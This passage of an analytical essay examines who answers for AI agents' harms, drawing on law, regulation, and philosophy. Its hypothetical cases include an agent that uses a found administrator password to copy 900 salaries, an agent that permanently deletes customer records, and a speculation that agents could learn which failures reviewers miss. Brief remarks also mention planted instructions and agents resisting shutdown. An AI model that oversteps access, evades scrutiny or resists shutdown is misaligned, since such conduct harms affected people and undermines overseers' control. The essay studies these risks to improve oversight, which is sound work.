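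If the retailer's purchasing agent orders 50,000 boxes from a supplier's sales agent at three in the morning, the retailer can't get out of the contract merely because no one was awake to approve the order. It may still have other arguments, such as that the supplier must have noticed the order was a mistake. The drafters of the 1999 law described electronic agents as tools and thought that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. They had software with preset instructions in mind, but they also foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. That leaves some doubt about whether the retailer would be bound by an order far outside anything it asked for.

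Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

Under the ban, defendants can still present evidence about causation, about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and about the fault of others, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. California's general rule on negligence also remains, so an injured person who relies on it still has to show a lack of ordinary care. In a Californian court, the retailer couldn't use the defense that the agent deleted the records by itself, but it could argue that no careful retailer would have expected the agent to overlook the billing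 table, or that the agent's developer was more at fault. Much of the evidence for these arguments would also be evidence of the agent's independence, so the effect of AB 316 will depend on how firmly judges separate the permitted arguments from the banned defense.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software but doesn't mention AI, though Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems and software as a service among the products the directive covers.

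A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. Proving this about an AI agent could be very hard for an ordinary person, so the directive helps claimants in five situations:

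- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to, the court presumes a defect.
- If the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court presumes a defect.
- If the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use, the court also presumes a defect.
- If the product is shown to be defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
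- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. It can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the harm, or exclude that liability through a contract with the injured person.

This liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, and a company that develops software for its own use counts as one. The maker of a defective component, which might include the developer of the underlying model, can also be liable. A company that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service can be liable too. If a retailer only runs an agent it bought, its liability would normally fall under other national laws, which the directive leaves in place.

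It protects individuals, and it covers damage including death, injury and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A family whose agent destroys its photo archive might have a claim, but the retailer couldn't claim for its customer database. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. That might matter for language models, whose behaviour often surprises the people who build them. But a developer that had published test results showing the same kind of behaviour would have trouble using this defence.

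None of these laws requires a person to have approved the harmful step. They also don't pick out any individual inside the company.

### Named managers in British finance

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm allocates its key areas of business to named managers, whom the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must approve. A formal statement sets out what each manager is responsible for, and managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in their area. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, note that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally. A manager who answers for 500 staff doesn't see most of what they do, just as a manager who answers for AI agents wouldn't see most of what the agents do.

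The FCA has decided to apply this regime to AI as it stands. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of existing powers, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Six days later, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that contains no new rules. As National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises it, senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and get expert help where they need it. The FCA will also expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

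*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA commissioned, came to a more qualified conclusion. It uses the same five roles for people as Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer. The review found that the Senior Managers Regime works well while people direct the AI, work alongside it or decide on its recommendations. Oversight gets more difficult once people only authorise actions the AI has prepared. When they only observe, Mills expects accountability to stay clear but to be "harder to exercise", because a manager will struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

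No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. That is decent evidence that the regime works for current uses of AI, but weaker evidence that it would work for unattended agents. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out themselves.

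Some firms and politicians wanted to know what "reasonable steps" means for more autonomous systems. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complained that the October paper shed little light on the regulator's expectations (Rundle, 2026). A manager might reasonably wonder whether reading a monthly report on the agent is enough, or whether somebody should have tested the agent on unusual cases first.

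The standard of reasonable steps also means that a manager who took sensible precautions may have to explain a harm but face no penalty. In Bovens's terms this is still accountability, since a penalty was possible.

### Owners who can't stop the agent

Critics can accept all of this law and still object that it often settles who pays without showing who could have prevented the harm. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers decided the case without any. An airline employee had told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Somebody could presumably have corrected the answer earlier, but the decision doesn't identify who.

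Defenders can reply that a company that has to pay has a reason to find that person. This is plausible for large or frequent losses, but Air Canada had to pay only C$812.02 in total, probably less than a proper investigation would have cost.

Naming an owner in advance seems to solve the problem only if the owner has some power over the agent. In financial firms, accountability for AI systems and the knowledge and data needed to oversee them are typically spread across separate departments, according to Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions.

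Something similar could easily happen at the retailer. Suppose the inventory lists the head of customer service as the agent's owner, but the infrastructure team set its permissions, an outside supplier runs it, and it starts at two in the morning. If it deletes one batch of 500 records a minute, it will finish all 24 in less than half an hour. The head of customer service can explain the loss to the board the next day, and might lose a bonus over it, but could not have prevented it.

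The philosophers who deny a responsibility gap would hold some person responsible, but not necessarily the owner named in the inventory. Himmelreich's argument applies to the person who decided to deploy the agent. Nyholm's questions about who could monitor and stop the agent point towards the supplier and the infrastructure team.

The best reply is that the retailer created this problem and can fix it. It can give the owner the right to refuse a deployment, limit the agent's permissions and switch it off. It can require the supplier to provide logs and an emergency stop, and have the agent pause after the first batch until someone has checked that batch. In British finance, senior managers have a personal reason to insist on such powers, because without them it would be hard to show that they had taken reasonable steps. If the company names an owner but withholds these powers, the people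 who made that arrangement should answer for it.

I find this reply convincing for powers the company can grant. But a small retailer can't change how the developer trained the model, and it may have little influence over a large supplier's terms. An off-switch also helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and each deletion command was valid. The owner would have had a better chance of preventing the deletions if they had insisted on release approval before the agent started.

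## The view that accountability carries over only where a person can intervene

The head of customer service officially owned the retailer's agent but had no way to prevent the deletions. Some people who agree that the retailer must answer for its agent would still object to holding the manager accountable. They think a person can fairly answer for an agent's act only if they had the information, authority and time to stop or correct it.

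*Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, uses these three conditions to define meaningful oversight. Under this definition, a theoretical ability to intervene is not enough. The definition concerns oversight, but a view about accountability follows easily from it. If a company never gave someone the practical means to intervene, it can't reasonably ask why they didn't.

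### Information, authority and time

Suppose an accounts clerk approves an agent's payment of £8,400 to a regular supplier. The prompt shows the right name and amount, but it doesn't show that the agent took new bank details from an email that morning. The email was fraudulent. The clerk had the authority to refuse and all day to decide, but didn't know the bank details had changed. If the prompt had shown the old and new account numbers side by side, the company could fairly ask why the clerk didn't phone the supplier.

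A person can notice a problem without having the authority to stop it. Suppose a call-centre employee sees that an agent is paying every refund twice, but only the outside supplier can pause the agent. The employee should answer for any failure to report the problem, but not for the refunds.

Whether a person has time to intervene depends on the agent's speed as well as their own. At 500 records a minute, the retailer's agent deletes 5,000 records in the ten minutes it might take someone to wake up, log in and understand an alert. About 125 of those records would belong to contract holders. With a tested backup, the person could still correct the mistake the next morning.

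People can influence how far they meet these conditions, which creates a difficulty for the view. If lacking information excuses a manager, the manager has a reason not to ask for it. The view is plausible only if it also counts information the person could reasonably have obtained, and if someone else has a duty to make intervention possible.

Artzt and deVadoss give that duty to the organisation. They want the law to focus less on whether a person is nominally in the loop and more on who delegated authority to the agent. Choosing to let an agent act without prior review would create legal duties for the organisation. It would have to define the agent's authority in advance, and where several companies are involved, they would have to agree on who is responsible for what. They also want mandatory human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing,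 healthcare, finance and public benefits.

For the company, the conditional view leads to much the same result as the view that existing accountability carries over. The two views differ more for individuals, and most over what should happen before anything goes wrong. After a failure, British regulators can ask whether a manager took reasonable steps. On the conditional view, the retailer should have established before the agent started that someone could stop it. If nobody could, the people who decided to run it anyway should answer for the result.

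### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns much of this into legal duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, which are roughly the developers of these systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. A provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

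- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Most of this list concerns information and authority. It doesn't include time, although people could hardly oversee a system "effectively" if it always finished before they could react.

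Article 14 also doesn't generally require a system to wait for human approval, although people must be able to intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

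The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months and notify providers of risks, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

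These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley reports that it came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that form part of products already subject to EU safety rules. Those products include medical devices and machinery, according to National Law Review.

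Most general-purpose agents probably fall outside both articles most of the time. IAPP says that whether a stand-alone system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, its function and how an organisation uses it, so two systems that run on the same model can be classified differently. The retailer's agent could therefore delete 12,000 customer records without Article 14 applying, but it would very likely count as high-risk if the retailer used it to shortlist job candidates.

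This test is harder to apply to software that chooses its own steps. Suppose an office manager asks a general-purpose agent to clear a recruitment inbox, and the agent decides to sort the applications from strongest to weakest. Nobody at the company decided to use AI to rank applicants. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. Agents of this kind would be a good test of those guidelines.

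### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which applies to any organisation that deploys them. It starts from the position that deploying organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and sets out how to make that accountability meaningful. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations are still legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

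IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletions and payments. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median, or when an action would exceed a limit the user has set, such as a maximum price for purchases. The retailer's deletions would need approval because they are permanent, even if nobody suspected a mistake.

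IMDA suggests that organisations could require a written reason before someone decides on a high-risk action, and says that approvers should know the subject well enough to judge it. Both IMDA and AWS recommend that requests make the risk clear and that the software block an action by default if nobody is available to approve it, so that the agent waits until someone can decide.

Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, considered whether people could intervene when it decided what to delegate to an AI agent. It scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve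 it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems. The case shows how a company can apply the idea, but we can't tell from it how well the reviewers perform because Dayos reports savings in licence fees but no error rates.

The EU's AI Act places design duties directly on the provider. In its framework, IMDA instead expects the deployer to secure much of what those duties cover by contract, including disclosures about what the agent can do and logs of the tools it used. If the supplier doesn't offer enough control, IMDA advises the deployer to find another supplier or give the agent less to do. This advice is useful to a small retailer that can't negotiate with a large supplier, because the retailer can still refuse to connect the agent to its live customer database.

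IMDA suggests that organisations deploying agents give separate duties to leaders, product teams, security teams and users. At the accountancy firm PwC Singapore, for instance, a "use case owner" answers for the responsible use of a report-writing system and must ensure suitable human oversight. A technical team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

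### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

A broader group of researchers, companies and government bodies reached a similar position in July 2026. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists human oversight as the last of ten principles.

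In Principle 10, Bengio and colleagues say that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of steps. They instead want human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. If the agent proves reliable, the organisation can relax the approval requirements, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

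Developers have to build the mechanisms that make an agent pause and ask for approval, and use data on its performance to decide when approval can be relaxed. Deployers choose forms of oversight to suit each kind of action. When agents pass work to other agents or across company boundaries, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the oversight coherent. A separate principle on interruptibility requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the controls. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

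Earned autonomy is sensible, but a good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an agent completes 200 jobs without an error, its true error rate could still be about 1.5%, because an agent with that error rate has roughly a 5% chance of completing 200 jobs without a mistake (0.985²⁰⁰). At 1,000 jobs a month, that would mean about 15 failures. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed an error and that future jobs resemble past ones. A retailer whose agent had only deleted duplicate records would know very little about how it handles repair contracts.

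Once an agent can act without approval, the person who used to approve its actions no longer has a chance to intervene. On the view that accountability depends on having that chance, the person who should answer for a mistake is whoever decided that the agent's record was good enough to stop requiring approval.

### Why oversight may get harder as agents improve

A company may meet all three conditions when it introduces an agent and later stop meeting them, even if it changes no settings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", in that people who oversee agents gradually lose the abilities they need for the job.

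The argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Agents make oversight harder still because they produce plans, reasoning and records of tool use faster than anyone can read them. Users also have to check for safety while pursuing their own goals. As agents improve, errors become rarer and users have less reason to look closely, but the remaining errors may require the most expertise to spot.

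Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect the agent's future behaviour. Developers often train models on people's reactions to the models' output. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training could favour output that discourages scrutiny, even if nobody intends this. The agent might also learn which failures users rarely notice.

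The evidence for the parts of this argument varies. Researchers have studied loss of skill and attention under automation for decades, and the programmers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts such as trusting a good-looking plan. But one of the more striking findings the paper cites, reduced brain connectivity in people using language models, comes from research on essay writing, not on supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

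They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to agents at all. Better explanations would help, in their view, but explanations can be wrong, and a tired reviewer may not read them.

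Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are for the company deploying the agent to carry out. Its reviewers could record their own decision before they see the agent's, take regular breaks, and sometimes do the underlying work without AI. The company could also make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents that ask for attention less often and at better moments. All of this takes time, which most companies hope to save by using agents.

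### Whether a duty of oversight can do harm

If people can't oversee a system, a rule that requires them to do so may be worse than useless. Ben Green made this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), before the current wave of agents. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assumed, without testing it, that people could perform the oversight expected of them. The available evidence suggested that people couldn't.

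According to Green, such policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can promise that an official will check the results, and so adopt a system it would otherwise struggle to defend. The promise creates a false sense of security, and when the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can shift attention to the official. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

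Green was writing about systems that mostly advised officials, such as those that produce risk scores. His objection seems at least as strong for agents, because a reviewer may have to judge a long series of actions instead of one score. It also exposes a weakness in Article 14, which requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily stop people from having it.

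Defenders of the conditional view can reply that a company can test oversight before relying on it. In guidance on deploying OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA recommends checking in advance that human approval works as intended, for example by attempting actions that the agent's restrictions should block. This shows whether the software stops for approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to test whether the reviewer notices problems. If a reviewer misses the errors, the company can give them a break, a different task or more training.

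The retailer could mix 20 faulty deletion requests into a month's normal ones, using a copy of the database so that a wrong approval does no damage. If the reviewer catches only six, the retailer shouldn't rely on that checkpoint. Even if the reviewer catches all 20, their true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, because a reviewer who misses 14% of errors would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and nobody at the retailer had thought of the repair contracts. Once the agent is in use, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule it and how quickly they respond, which could reveal a decline between tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start aiming for good scores instead of careful review.

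The reply incorporates much of Green's objection. He too wanted agencies to provide evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and he wanted the public to review and approve that evidence before an agency adopted the algorithm. Private companies rarely face a similar public review. A retailer that tests its own reviewers can set the pass mark, and it has a commercial reason to set it low. The results would still be useful after an accident, because they would show whether the retailer had good reason to think its reviewer could catch the mistake. If the reviewer had failed the test and the retailer ran the agent anyway, the reviewer would have a strong defence for clicking "approve", but the manager who saw the results would not have a strong defence.

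## The view that autonomous action leaves nobody properly responsible

Suppose the retailer takes every precaution that the conditional view asks for. The head of customer service can stop the agent, the reviewer has passed a test with planted errors, and the approval prompt shows a random sample of 20 of the 12,000 records. There is still about a 60% chance that the sample contains no contract holder. If it contains none, the reviewer can read it carefully, see nothing wrong and approve, and the agent then deletes the 300 contract holders' records.

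The retailer may have to pay for this loss. But some philosophers would say that nobody is properly responsible for it, in the sense of deserving blame, and that such cases will become more common as machines choose more of their own steps.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for this problem. He was writing about learning machines, which change their own rules while they are in use, and he mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. His argument has four steps:

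1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as specified is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
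3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it meets after it leaves the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Some of the harm that learning machines do therefore has no responsible person.

Matthias uses a candle as an example of a product with an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. He contrasts this with a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach an optimum, but couldn't have predicted this wait. The wait isn't a manufacturing flaw either, because the system learns by trial and error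 and has to make some errors to improve.

Matthias argues that having a person check the machine often cannot solve this problem, because the machine is too fast or has information the person lacks, or because checking costs too much. One of his examples is a system for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas, which nobody would need if an experienced pathologist were available to check every diagnosis.

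AI agents don't fit the third step exactly. The model inside a typical agent doesn't learn while it works, because the developer fixes its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) before release. But nobody can read from those numbers what the model will do with a particular database. Matthias described this opacity in the neural networks of his day. An agent's behaviour also depends on the files and error messages it comes across. So a weaker version of the step holds, in which nobody has specified the agent's behaviour in advance, although tests can show roughly how often it goes wrong.

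Critics can use this weaker version against him. A company that knows its agent fails one job in 200 can't say which job will fail, but it can expect failures. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people can be to blame for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system. Their examples are a military commander whose unpredictable weapon kills civilians, and a manager who allows a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behavior.

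Matthias would say that a failure rate can't rule out a particular error, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when one happens. But he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, so the disagreement is about cases where the risk was known, disclosed and reasonable to take. Nobody decided to delete those 300 records, and if the retailer's decision to use the agent was reasonable, it is hard to blame anyone for that either.

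Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept that responsibility gaps exist but don't find them troubling. In their view, bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this argument assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care. Engineers have such standards for bridges, but people disagree about what the standard for AI should be. Letting technical experts set it could also allow them to excuse one another.

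### Four gaps with different causes

Blame is only one of the things that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame, given what they intended, knew or controlled | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their own reasons to others | A doctor can't explain to a patient how she reached a diagnosis with the help of AI |
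| Public accountability | A public official who can explain a decision to citizens | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders can't easily examine |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Managers consider only a system's technical benefits |

Matthias was concerned with gaps in culpability, which he attributed to machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. Other causes include trade secrecy and outsourcing. Some US states, for example, hired private contractors to build systems for allocating welfare benefits, and the contractors were unable or unwilling to explain the systems' mistakes.

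A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. If the retailer could reconstruct exactly why its agent ignored the billing table, it could give the 300 customers an honest explanation. That would help with moral accountability, but neither the explanation nor compensation would show that anyone could have known about the problem beforehand.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to design against all four gaps at once. One of their conditions is that, for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and can't do, and knows that others may legitimately hold them responsible for that action. The retailer could meet this condition by choosing someone before the agent starts. That person would have accepted the role, but still might not have been able to foresee the deletion.

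### Many hands

Even when people do have control over an agent, each of them may have only part of it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, traces the phrase "many hands", which Bovens also used, to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson on the moral responsibility of public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. In the retailer's case, there are at least four parties:

- The developer trained the model and may know from tests how often it overlooks relevant data, but has never seen the retailer's database.
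- The deployer, the retailer's management, chose the task and could have found out about the repair contracts, but can't inspect the model.
- The infrastructure team configured the agent and gave it permission to delete records, because someone had described the job as a routine clean-up.
- The approver could have refused, but saw only a valid command and a sample with no visible errors.

Together, these people had enough information to prevent the deletion. The billing team knew about the contracts, and the developer may have known the agent's weaknesses. Each of the four can truthfully say they lacked a fact that someone else had.

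This could mean that a responsible person exists but is hard to find. Perhaps the infrastructure team ignored a warning, in which case a good investigation would show who was responsible. It could also mean that four people each made a small mistake that wouldn't normally deserve much blame. Together, the mistakes explain the loss, but that doesn't make any one of the four responsible for all of it.

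Companies may also benefit from the confusion. Kolt cites research suggesting that AI firms may create the problem of many hands on purpose. He warns that people who build and run agents could point to an agent's autonomy to escape liability, which Nissenbaum described as using the computer as a scapegoat. Deliberately dividing up control so that nobody would have to answer would be a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the people who arranged it knew what they were doing.

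### The person who clicked "approve"

When harm has no obvious culprit, the wrong person can also end up taking the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

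One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The automatic safety system responded, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

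A front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the plant's managers had ignored the clogging for weeks and cut corners on valve testing, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems, wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

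Someone who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position. The deployer decides what the prompt shows, how many prompts arrive in an hour and what happens to an employee who holds up the work. The approver can only say yes or no. After a loss, the record shows that this employee authorised the action at a particular time, but nobody has to sign for the decision to leave the billing table out of the prompt. Approvers may be even more exposed to blame than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the agent couldn't have gone ahead without their approval. That makes the approval look like the decisive choice, even if the approver couldn't have seen the problem.

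Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, while Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed. The two problems can easily occur together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note, citing the philosopher John Danaher, that people who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

Elish's concept of the crumple zone doesn't fit every approver who gets blamed. The accounts clerk who paid the fraudster, for example, would have deserved some of the blame if the prompt had shown the changed bank details. The concept also doesn't specify how much control an approver must have to deserve blame. The conditions of information, authority and time are a better guide, and under them the retailer's careful reviewer would not be to blame.

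### Misuse rules and a step nobody asked for

The older rules for computer systems are hardest to apply when an agent takes a step that nobody requested. Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a report on staff overtime. The agent has no access to the payroll database, but it finds an administrator's password in an old script on a shared drive, logs in with it and copies the salaries of all 900 employees into the report. The analyst didn't know the password existed.

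If an employee had done this, it would be an ordinary case of misuse, and an investigator would ask who used the password and whether they knew they weren't allowed to. But an agent used the password, and the company can't discipline an agent. The account records lead to the analyst, who neither intended the login nor knew about it.

Misuse rules still work in several versions of this case, because the investigator can find a person whose own conduct was wrong. The analyst may have known that the agent lacked access and told it to get the data by any means. An outsider may have planted an instruction in a document for the agent to find. The administrator who left a password in a shared script broke the rules by accident, which NIST's definition of misuse also covers.

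The rules fail if the analyst gave a reasonable instruction and no outsider was involved. The company can discipline the administrator for storing the password badly, but that was a different and lesser offence than taking 900 salaries. If the agent had got in through a fault that nobody knew about, there might have been no human misuse.

Criminal law has a stricter version of the same problem, because many offences require intent or knowledge. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised, and the analyst did neither. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argues that the unpredictable behaviour of AI may upset the criminal law's usual assumptions about what a defendant intended, knew or could foresee. An analyst who had seen the agent take passwords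 before and kept using it would be in a weaker position, at least for offences that require only recklessness.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Kolt discusses, propose that where intention is missing, courts could treat an agent as if it had intended what it did, or ask whether its conduct met an objective standard, and then hold people liable on that basis. They also argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. Their approach would help the employees whose salaries became known to claim compensation, but convicting the analyst because of an intention that a court had assigned to software would be much harder to justify.

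### Ownership rules and the same step

Under ownership rules, the investigator doesn't need to find anyone who meant to do harm, only someone who was in charge of the system and made choices about it. For example, the agent's owner may have let it search the shared drive, or have run it without deny rules for password files. The owner has to explain these choices, and may deserve blame for them if the danger was well known.

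The overtime report, however, involves more than one system. The finance department owns the agent, human resources owns the payroll database, and the administrator's team owns the script. Each owner can give a reasonable account of their own system. The payroll database correctly accepted a valid password, and the agent's owner never connected the agent to that database. The harm arose because the agent combined the systems in a way none of the owners had chosen. The company could fix this by making the agent's owner answer for everything the agent does on any system. That would work well for explanations but is less convincing for blame, because the owner would be answering for other departments' passwords.

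Ownership rules also have trouble when someone outside the company makes the relevant choice. Suppose the agent had always stopped at access errors until the developer replaced the model overnight. The owner's last decision about the agent was sensible at the time, and they may not have known they needed to revisit it. They could still be at fault for having no procedure to test new versions. But if they did test the new version and this behaviour didn't appear, they would still have to explain the incident to the board, even though the rule hasn't identified anyone who did something wrong.

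### Why the tools of agency law don't work on software

The law has long dealt with people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers and company directors. It calls them agents, and whoever they act for is the principal. To show what is difficult about governing AI agents, Kolt draws on this body of law and on economists' work on how a principal can control an agent who knows more and may have different interests. He doesn't claim that agency law applies directly to AI agents, which aren't legal persons.

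In one of his examples, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The user doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or how to find customers. Under American agency law, a human agent should fill such gaps by working out what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes by asking. This standard is useful for judging steps the user didn't request. For example, a reasonable assistant wouldn't treat a request for an overtime report as permission to use an administrator's password.

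It is harder to make an AI agent keep to the standard, because the usual tools depend on features of people that software lacks:

- **Incentives.** A commission or a share of the profits works because human agents want money. Developers could in principle build software that values its own resources, but this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that an AI agent's failures are often due to a lack of competence and not of motivation. The retailer's agent had nothing to gain by ignoring the billing table.
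- **Monitoring.** Apart from the problem of speed, some of an agent's work, such as business decisions, is hard to judge even afterwards. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may fail in similar ways. Monitoring also only identifies problems.
- **Sanctions.** Like dismissal, fines, prison and public disgrace don't deter software. A company can shut an agent down, but this may be expensive if important work depends on it, and some agents might resist.

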